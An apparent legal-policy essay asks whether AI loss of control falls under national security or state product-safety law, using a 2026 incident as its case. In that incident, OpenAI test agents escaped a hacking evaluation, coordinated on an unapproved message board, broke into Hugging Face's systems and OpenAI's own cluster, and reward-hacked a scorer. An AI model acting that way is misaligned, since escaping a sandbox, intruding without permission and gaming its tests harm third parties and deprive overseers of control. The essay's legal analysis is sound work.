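# Is AI Loss of Control a National-Security Matter or a Product-Safety Harm? The Legal Category and State Power to Legislate

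## Loss of control and the two legal categories it could fall under

In AI policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. American law has no separate category for this. Lawmakers and courts can treat it as a threat to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility, or as a danger to the public from a company's product or conduct, which states ordinarily regulate. Their choice may affect who can write rules for AI developers, who can sue them, and whether a state AI law survives a challenge in court. The question was largely hypothetical until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.

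### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its models' hacking skills before deciding what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and work through a long task by itself) has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents got past the controls, reached the internet and looked on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, for help with the test.

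The agents ended up inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists 41 Hugging Face machines on which agents ran their own code, at least one machine over which they gained full administrative control, and four private code repositories they downloaded. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

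Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents harvested credentials for its cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and internal messaging, and they copied private test data, some of it into public repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's own timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) excerpts. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. OpenAI (2026), in updates to the notice first admitting its part, counted four affected accounts at four outside services. OpenAI's test also harmed OpenAI itself. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and read hundreds of stored secrets, although the company says that no customer data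 of its own was affected. The harm was to data, credentials and the time of the people who had to rebuild, and nobody reported a physical injury.

When people found out matters for any later argument about fault. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and locked down the server that the agents had been abusing. Hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

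Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help and cut off the agents on 13 July. On 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were, it made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, over activity on its internal network. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents, OpenAI learned what they had done when its staff matched credentials they had recovered to ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

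The published accounts give different dates, mostly because they cover different stretches of the same events.

| Dates (2026) | Source | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| May to 19 July | OpenAI | The wider pattern, from the first unauthorised messages between agents in training to the attack on OpenAI's own cluster |
| 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, in Schneier on Security | Every hostile action that Hugging Face could reconstruct, including preparations on the Modal customer's application |
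| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems |

Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's statement that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which fits the shortest of these periods. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a fourth set of dates, 26 June to 13 July, as the period OpenAI set for their investigation. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The later attack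 on OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit.

The counts are also compatible, because they measure different things. OpenAI's test runs launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that they had improvised without OpenAI's approval, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR's figure of more than 70,000 covers messages and files on that board. Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 covers only the attacker actions that its staff could recover from logs. METR found hundreds of agents, but Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", probably because the traffic looked like one campaign from its side.

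### Loss of control, misalignment and frontier models

Researchers often use "loss of control" more narrowly than it is used here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The July intrusion would not meet that definition, because Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and by the end of the month it had locked away the models responsible. The intrusion does meet the wider definition, because for at least eight days after the attack began, agents had been doing things that OpenAI had not authorised and did not know about. The wider definition is more useful for a legal inquiry, since a court or regulator can only act on an event that people survive and recover from.

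Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. It is a property of the system, while loss of control is an event, and either can occur without the other. A misaligned model may never leave its test environment. People can also lose control of AI without any hidden defect, and the Singapore document includes cases in which humans passively cede control or deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

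In July the two came together. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score by any route open to them, which researchers call reward hacking. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Hugging Face and OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. METR's investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack continued after one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized". The effort gained nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

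A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators who need a more precise definition often use training compute, for example more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. Such a threshold can cover a model that nobody outside the company has ever used. This matters because the model behind most of the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A commercially available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part with reduced safeguards, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity according to the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Anyone who calls the incident a product-safety failure has to explain how an unreleased prototype counts as a product.

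Loss of control also differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately turns an AI system to a harmful end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, separates the two in its chapter on risks. It lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, beside ordinary unreliability. Under that scheme, the July intrusion is a malfunction that took the form of a cyberattack. Hugging Face, the victim, could not tell this from its side. On 16 July it was still wondering whether an attacker had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one, and its logs could not have settled the matter. Only OpenAI's admission took the event out of the misuse category. Even then the event did not fit neatly, because people at OpenAI had told the models to hack and had switched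 off the safeguards that would have made them refuse, although they had not chosen the target.

The malfunction heading also covers a very wide range of severity. The first edition of the expert assessment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". The next, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical and recorded that some experts gave credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction. Opinion remained split in 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the newest edition as reporting that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others sufficiently likely, and that regaining control could be expensive or impossible. According to Inside Privacy's *International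 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the conditions for such an outcome include systems learning to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

The agents in July did some of this over several days, against one company and in pursuit of a test score, which puts the incident at the contained end of the range. It is good evidence that agents can leave a test environment and do damage, but much weaker evidence about whether people could fail to regain control. The two ends of the range suggest different legal categories, because a breach that takes a company a week to repair looks like something courts handle every day, while a system that no one can shut down looks like something for which governments keep armed forces.

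### Federal power, state power and preemption

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, most of them in Article I. They include the powers to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, raise armies, and declare war. Because the Supreme Court reads the commerce power broadly, Congress could almost certainly regulate the training and sale of frontier models as interstate business, without calling them a security matter.

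Unlike Congress, a state can legislate on a new hazard without pointing to a specific grant of power. Each state has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. The Tenth Amendment confirms that states keep the powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. Building codes, medical licences, food inspection, and most of the law of negligence and consumer fraud are based on the police power. States have much less power over defense and diplomacy. Article I forbids them to make treaties. Without the consent of Congress, they also may not keep troops in peacetime, or wage war unless invaded or in imminent danger.

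When valid federal law and state law collide, federal law wins. That is the effect of the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to them. Lawyers call the displacement of state law preemption, and courts recognise three kinds:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. In 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. Disputes then turn on how far the words reach.
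- **Field preemption.** Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains even for state rules that agree with the federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal alien-registration rules on this ground, although Arizona had copied the federal duty.
- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. The second version is the more elastic, and Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that judges should give it up, because it lets them infer purposes that Congress never enacted.

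All three require a federal law that displaces the state law, usually a statute or an agency regulation issued under one. A president's view that states should stay out of AI does not by itself displace a state law. The main exception is foreign-affairs preemption, under which courts have sometimes set aside a state law without relying on a federal statute. This is one area where classifying loss of control as a national-security matter could have an effect that it does not have elsewhere.

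Courts begin a preemption case with a presumption in favour of state law. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), a dispute over Illinois's regulation of grain warehouses, the Supreme Court said that it starts from the assumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Illinois still lost much of the case, because the presumption only resolves doubts about what Congress intended, and Congress had left little doubt that the federal scheme was exclusive for warehouses that took federal licences.

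In two later cases, the presumption against preemption helped injured people sue under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a Florida woman sued the manufacturer of her pacemaker after it failed. Medtronic argued that a federal statute expressly barring certain state requirements for medical devices blocked her claims. The Court read that clause narrowly, partly because of the presumption, and let the claims go ahead. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician had lost her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and a jury found that the drug's label should have warned more strongly. The manufacturer argued that the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. The Court upheld the verdict and held that the presumption still applied despite long federal regulation of drugs, because states had long protected people from dangerous products.

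The limits of the presumption against preemption may matter as much for AI as the presumption itself. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court refused to apply it to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because the federal government had regulated maritime commerce since the early years of the republic. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Wyeth*, so advocates on either side could cite the case that favors them. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court also declined to apply the presumption where Congress had written an express preemption clause, and lower courts disagree about whether that holds for health and safety claims. A judge who sees the control of AI systems as a matter of public safety will therefore tend to start with a presumption in the state's favor, while one who sees it as a matter of defense or foreign relations may not.

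### One incident, two possible cases

An official in Washington could write that in the July incident, autonomous agents broke into the production systems of a company on which AI developers widely rely, used techniques that OpenAI expects hostile actors to copy, and then compromised the network of a leading American AI laboratory. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who writes Schneier on Security, asked his readers to suppose that the model had come from a Chinese company, and wrote that this would be an international crisis. His hypothetical changes only the developer's nationality, not what the agents did or took.

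A lawyer in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could use the same record to draft a complaint alleging that a company ran a hazardous test with reduced safeguards, did not stop when its own alarms went off in June, and injured another business and several bystanders. This account involves no foreign power or military target.

Schneier asked why no one was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. He compared the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led to his conviction under the act. An ordinary federal prosecution would not need the national-security label, but it would need proof of someone's intent. The appeals court in the Morris case held that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to gain unauthorised access, though not that he meant to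 cause damage. In July 2026 no person at OpenAI had chosen to enter Hugging Face's systems.

The security file and the consumer complaint could both be accurate, and the facts alone don't require choosing between them. Whether the file in Washington describes a national-security matter in a sense that binds a court depends first on what that phrase means in law.

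## What "national security" means in law

Federal law contains no general definition of national security. Laura K. Donohue found in *The Limits of National Security* (2011) that Congress used the term more than 100 times in the National Security Act of 1947 without defining it. Congress also left it undefined in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which uses it more than two dozen times. When Congress or a president has defined the term, the definition has usually applied to a single law, and its wording has varied with that law's purpose.

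| Law | Key words | What officials decide with them |
|---|---|---|
| Classified Information Procedures Act (1980) | "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States" | Which evidence needs protection in a federal criminal trial |
| Executive Order 13526 (2009) | "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States" | Which government information they may classify |
| Foreign-investment statute, 50 U.S.C. 4565 | includes "homeland security" and "its application to critical infrastructure" | Which foreign purchases of American businesses the president may block |
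| Critical-infrastructure definition, 42 U.S.C. 5195c | "a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | Which systems are vital enough for federal protection planning |
| Defense Production Act, defining "national defense" | "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity" | Which orders suppliers must fill first |

### Narrow and broad definitions

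The narrow definition comes from the law on classified information. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act to prevent leaks of classified material in criminal trials while protecting defendants' rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*. The definition is a single line in the U.S. Code (2021), and President Obama's order on classification uses almost the same words. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy", a provision reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*.

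Under this wording, an AI system that escapes control is a national-security matter if it affects the armed forces or the country's dealings with other governments. On the published facts, the Hugging Face break-in affected neither. But the wording is looser than it looks, and Donohue calls it amorphous. If the same agents had broken into a ministry in Paris, the incident would have become a question of foreign relations, even though the agents' conduct and OpenAI's mistakes would have been the same.

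The foreign-investment statute has a much wider definition. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block them. In 2007 Congress told officials to read national security in this statute as including homeland security and critical infrastructure. The committee has used this latitude on businesses outside the defense industry. Under pressure from the committee, for example, a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr in 2020. But the committee can only review deals that involve a foreign buyer or investor, so it would have nothing to review if an American developer lost control of its own model.

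The legal definition of critical infrastructure does not require foreign involvement. Congress enacted it in October 2001 and later adopted it for the Homeland Security Act. It covers physical or virtual systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would do serious damage to security, the economy, public health or safety, or "any combination of those matters". An electricity grid qualifies if losing it would seriously damage any one of these. Showing that an AI agent attacked critical infrastructure therefore does not establish that the attack was a national-security matter, because the definition also covers systems vital to public safety.

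Congress used a narrower version in the foreign-investment statute, where an asset is critical infrastructure if losing it would debilitate national security. The definitions are circular because the statute also includes critical infrastructure in national security. Donohue found a similar circularity in the rules for government computer systems, where officials classify material because it concerns national security and then treat a system as a national-security system because it holds classified material.

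The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, has the broadest definition. It includes energy production and emergency preparedness, according to the text LegalFix reprints, and federal officials have used the act for hurricane relief. A serious AI accident could easily fall under a definition that wide.

None of these definitions by itself takes power away from a state. Each defines what federal officials may keep secret, block, protect or buy first. Anyone who argues that only the federal government may legislate on loss of control because it is a national-security matter also needs to identify a legal rule that excludes the states.

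### The food and drug inspector

In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court had to decide what "national security" meant in a statute that did not define it. The case concerned a man who inspected dangerous products.

Kendrick Cole was a food and drug inspector in New York for the Food and Drug Administration, then part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In November 1953 the department suspended him without pay. It alleged that he associated closely with people reported to be Communists, and had given money and services to an allegedly subversive organisation and attended its social gatherings. Cole declined to answer the charges or ask for a hearing. The department's secretary then dismissed him after determining that keeping him on was not "clearly consistent with the interests of national security".

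Cole was a veteran, and veterans could normally appeal a dismissal to the Civil Service Commission, whose decision bound the department. The government relied instead on a 1950 act that let the heads of certain agencies dismiss people in the interest of national security, with no appeal. Congress had named 11 agencies and let the president add others, and President Eisenhower had added all the rest. The commission refused to hear Cole's appeal, and two lower courts sided with the government. The government conceded that the dismissal was invalid if the ordinary rules applied, so the case depended on the 1950 act.

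Justice John Marshall Harlan II, writing for six of the nine justices, read "national security" narrowly. It covered activities "directly concerned with the Nation's safety, as distinguished from the general welfare". He defined the nation's safety as protection from "internal subversion or foreign aggression". This excluded government work that strengthened the country only by improving the general welfare.

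Harlan's main evidence was the list of agencies. Eight of the 11 dealt with military operations or weapons development, and the other three with international relations, internal security and stockpiles of strategic materials. If Congress had thought that all government work was national security, he reasoned, it would have given the power to every agency. The president's power to add agencies did not change his conclusion, because Congress had expected the president to choose which ones to add.

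Harlan also noted that the national-security label took away an employee's right to appeal. He would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to remove that protection without an overriding need, such as guarding defense secrets. If national security included everything that kept the country strong, as the government's reading implied, he reasoned that an incompetent inspector would threaten it more surely than one of doubtful loyalty. Agencies could then use the exception to replace the ordinary law of dismissal altogether.

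The Court ruled for Cole because the secretary had to find that his particular job affected national security, and she had not. She had made no such finding because Eisenhower's order, as Harlan read it, told agencies to dismiss anyone whose loyalty was in reasonable doubt, whatever the job. The Court left open whether a food inspector's job could ever affect national security.

Justice Tom Clark, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that nobody can tell in advance which jobs are sensitive, and that the janitor's job might turn out to be as sensitive as that of the most senior person in the building. Senators Joseph McCarthy and James Eastland reacted more angrily, accusing the Court of "one pro-Communist decision after another", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Federal Loyalty Program Ruled Not Applicable to Non-Sensitive Jobs*.

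Harlan's distinction is awkward for the common argument that frontier models are a national-security matter because leadership in AI makes the country richer and more innovative. Those benefits strengthen the country through the general welfare, which Harlan excluded from "national security". Food and drug inspection was about the closest thing the government had in the 1950s to testing a model for dangerous behaviour, and Harlan required a specific finding before it could count as security work. Clark's objection also applies to AI. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed an ExploitGym run that had set off an alarm and advised that the run need not stop.

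*Cole* binds courts only on the meaning of the 1950 act. Congress can adopt a wider definition in another law, as it did for foreign investment, and officials can make the finding that Cole's department did not make. The Defense Department has done this for ordinary jobs. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a review board could not review the merits of the department's decision that two employees were ineligible for positions it had designated as sensitive. One was an accounting technician and the other worked for the military's grocery stores, and neither needed access to classified information.

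Federal employees generally have a right to bargain collectively, but the president may exclude an agency if he determines that a primary function is "intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work". In March 2025, President Trump used this power to exclude about 40 agencies and subdivisions. They included Cole's former agency, the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026), and the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which is named in the order as published in the Federal Register (2025). The White House (2025) explained the choice of health agencies by citing COVID-19 and bird flu as proof that foreign pandemics affect national security.

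The order relies on a different statute, whose word "investigative" may cover inspectors even if "national security" does not. Unions sued, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the order after ruling that one of them had produced clear evidence that the administration was using the exclusion for unrelated policy goals. An appeals panel lifted the block in May 2025, partly because the case arose "in the national security context". The appeals court had not made a final decision on the blocks by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. An older ruling by the same court helps the government. It upheld President Reagan's exclusion of parts of the Marshals Service on the presumption that a president does his duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

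Courts can therefore limit what counts as national security when a president invokes it under a statute, but they do so with some reluctance. How a judge would classify a new hazard such as loss of control depends on which of its features the judge thinks matters.

### Four tests and four cases

No court has a checklist for this. The definitions and cases do suggest four features that could make a hazard a national-security matter.

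The hostile-actor test depends on who causes the harm. It comes from Harlan's phrase about subversion and aggression, and it remains in the foreign-investment statute's requirement of a foreign party. The target test depends on what is in danger, such as a military network or the power supply. The scale test depends on how large the harm is, as with the word "debilitating" in the critical-infrastructure definition.

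Under the capacity test, what matters is who has the means to respond. Congress used something like it in the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. A governor who wants the president to declare a major disaster must first find that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments". Federal help then adds to the state's own effort, and the state keeps its powers, which is a reason not to assume that states lack authority over problems too big for them to handle alone.

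In the table, "yes" means that the test favours treating the case as national security.

| Case | Hostile actor | Target | Scale | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | No | Doubtful | No | No, the companies contained it |
| An AI agent disables a power grid, with no hostile human behind it | No | Yes | Yes, if the blackout is wide or long | Divided |
| A foreign state steals a model's weights | Yes | Arguable | Not at the time of the theft | Yes |
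| A natural pandemic | No | Only on the broad definitions | Yes | Divided |

The tests come closest to agreement on Hugging Face, the only one of the four cases in which an AI system actually escaped control. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack the company, the damage was modest, and Hugging Face expelled the agents itself. The best contrary argument is that many AI developers depend on Hugging Face and that the agents also broke into a research cluster at a leading American laboratory, though this may make the incident important without making it debilitating. The hostile-actor test was also hard to apply in practice, because until OpenAI came forward, an official would have had to guess whether to respond militarily or call a company's lawyers.

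The tests give the most sharply different results for the power grid. In August 2003, without any enemy action, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and a software fault silenced the utility's alarms. Congress treated the blackout as a failure of engineering and management. In 2005 it responded by making reliability standards for the bulk power system mandatory under federal supervision. It still let states act to keep their own electric service safe and reliable, as long as they did nothing inconsistent with the federal standards.

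Ten years later Congress added emergency powers that arguably do not cover a runaway agent. The president can declare a "grid security emergency", after which the energy secretary can give orders to utilities. The triggers include a "malicious act using electronic communication", a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse and a solar storm. An AI agent that shut down substations while pursuing some other goal would do the damage of a cyberattack, but arguably without malice. A government lawyer might answer that an agent is malicious if its recorded reasoning shows that its access was unauthorised, as one agent's reasoning did in July. Courts have not had to decide whether software can act with malice.

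Stolen weights produce nearly the opposite pattern. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the theft would fully meet the hostile-actor test, and only the federal government has the spies, diplomats and sanctions to respond. But the theft itself would cause no immediate damage or injury, so under the scale test officials would have to wait for a later harm or count a potential one. Most people would immediately call this a national-security matter, which suggests that ordinary usage of the term depends more on the presence of a hostile actor than on the size of the damage.

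The COVID-19 pandemic is the most serious problem for the argument that a harm's scale makes it a national-security matter. The disease killed more than a million people in the United States, more than any of the country's wars. Despite that toll and the security language around the pandemic, governors still made most of the decisions about closing schools and businesses. They had long-standing authority to do so. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination as an exercise of a state's police power. In 2021 the Court blocked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's attempt to stop evictions across the country, partly because landlord-tenant relations are a matter for state law. The federal government did pay for vaccines and control the borders, so the result under the capacity test is mixed.

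Loss of control, unlike misuse, seldom involves a hostile human, so the hostile-actor test would leave nearly all of it, including a catastrophe, to ordinary public-safety law. The scale test would make the worst cases national-security matters. This is difficult for legislators, who have to write rules before they know how bad an event will be. A state statute aimed at catastrophic AI failures would invite the objection that it regulates national security, because it would cover exactly the events that the scale test assigns there. A statute about minor failures would avoid that objection but be much less useful. The pandemic suggests that the objection is weaker than it sounds, since states have always been allowed to prepare for disasters they could not handle alone.

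### What the label does

Some scholars of international relations doubt that any list of features settles what counts as security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde proposed that people make an issue a security matter through language, a process they called securitization. A speaker with some authority declares that the issue is an existential threat to something that must survive, such as a state or a way of life, and claims a right to handle it by extraordinary means, outside "the established rules of the game". This declaration is a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it.

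On this theory, the useful questions about loss of control are who calls it a security threat, to whom, and which ordinary rules would stop applying if the audience agreed. The FDA disputes show this process in a legal setting. In 1953 the government used the national-security label to deny an inspector his appeal, and in 2025 it used the label to take away inspectors' right to bargain. Food inspection itself had changed little between the two disputes. In law the audience includes judges, and Harlan in effect refused to accept the label.

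Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to move issues back into normal politics, where people can argue about them and opponents can win. Critics have objected that the theory says too little about whether a threat is real. An asteroid heading for Earth would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it a threat. Rita Floyd, a political theorist, has argued that securitization can be justified when a threat is real and the response is proportionate. The objection is a good one for AI, since the claim that people could irreversibly lose control of it could be true. Even if it is, the theory is right that there is still a choice between meeting the danger under ordinary rules and meeting it under extraordinary ones.

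Donohue explains how the label came to cover so many things by dividing the American idea of national security into four periods. Until 1898 the aim was chiefly to hold the Union together, and then to secure independence and economic growth. From 1898 to 1930 the country began trying to shape events abroad. From the 1930s to 1989, totalitarianism and then the Soviet Union made national security the interest that overrode all others. Since the fall of the Berlin Wall, she argues, officials have added risks of every kind, including climate change, drugs, crime and disease.

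Donohue also describes how, since 1989, officials have shifted their focus from adversaries and their intent to the effects of a threat. As a result, what she calls "actor-less threats", such as pandemics, have entered a field previously reserved for geopolitics. The likelihood of a risk also matters less than whether it could seriously disrupt the government. AI loss of control fits this description closely, although she was writing before it was much discussed in Washington. It involves no enemy, its probability is disputed, and the worst case would be an unprecedented disruption. Donohue objects that each addition strengthens the federal government, especially the president, at the expense of the constitutional structure that national security is supposed to protect.

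Her own definition would still cover some cases. She follows Alexander Hamilton in treating national security as the protection of the country's political institutions, so that they can provide for defense, keep the peace, regulate commerce and conduct foreign relations. On that view, an AI system that could disable the federal government would threaten national security even without a human enemy, but the July agents would not. Hamilton also gives the best answer to her worry. He thought the powers of defense should have no fixed limits because "it is impossible to foresee or define the extent and variety of national exigencies". A narrow definition adopted today may therefore exclude the next emergency.

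### The reverse effect in the European Union

Calling something a national-security matter tends to shift power to the federal government in the United States, but in the European Union it shifts power to the member states. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". For product rules, by contrast, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets EU institutions replace differing national rules with a single set so that goods and services can move freely among the 27 member states. Lawyers call this harmonisation, and Article 114 is the main legal basis of the EU's AI Act of 2024.

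The act's drafters therefore had to leave national security out of it. Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers in that field untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The act instead treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category that covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure common in American bills. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

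Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, together with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

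American officials would readily classify two of the Code's four risks, weapons and hacking, as national security matters. The European Commission can supervise them because the act treats them as risks of a product on the single market. If a member government got loss of control reclassified as national security, it would weaken the only regulator with authority over the whole market.

The product category also leaves a gap. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an internal prototype not meant for release may never reach that point. Most of the July attack came from such a prototype, so European regulators would face the same difficulty as an American lawyer bringing a product-safety complaint.

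In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecom companies keep customers' data, governments argued that EU law did not apply because the laws' aim was security. The Court of Justice accepted that each country defines its own essential security interests, but held that pursuing national security does not by itself exempt a national measure from EU law.

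## Suing over an AI system that escapes control: tort, nuisance and consumer protection

State courts can hold a company responsible for an accident without deciding whether it was also a national-security matter. They would mostly apply tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from whoever wronged them, or a court order to stop the conduct. State officials can also sue under consumer-protection statutes. Judges and legislators developed these rules for cars, chemicals and misleading advertisements, and in November 2026 California's attorney general used some of them against OpenAI.

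### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains claims for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta attributes the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's conduct rather than to a rogue machine. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and deliberately leaving out the safeguards it builds into released models. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

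NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Bonta compared AI to cars and toys at a press conference, saying the law for them was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." The word "test" matters because the prototype behind most of the July attack was never on sale.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", the figure that drew the most attention. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta has since spoken of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were brief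 escapes that hurt nobody.

Bonta describes some of the other incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), they include incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. The state alleges that agents reached employee records in other organisations' systems, including names, birth dates and addresses. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, agents also took non-public data from Australian government websites.

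The state wants a court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, stop the unfair practices, return money or property gained through them, and give up the profits of wrongdoing (disgorgement). NPR also mentions damages, but the complaint's title does not. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. That is small for a company that analysts expected to list on the stock market at a value of up to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. But the number of violations can grow quickly when each misleading statement counts as one. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, judges counted the misleading communications individually, and an appeals court in 2022 left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million.

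OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

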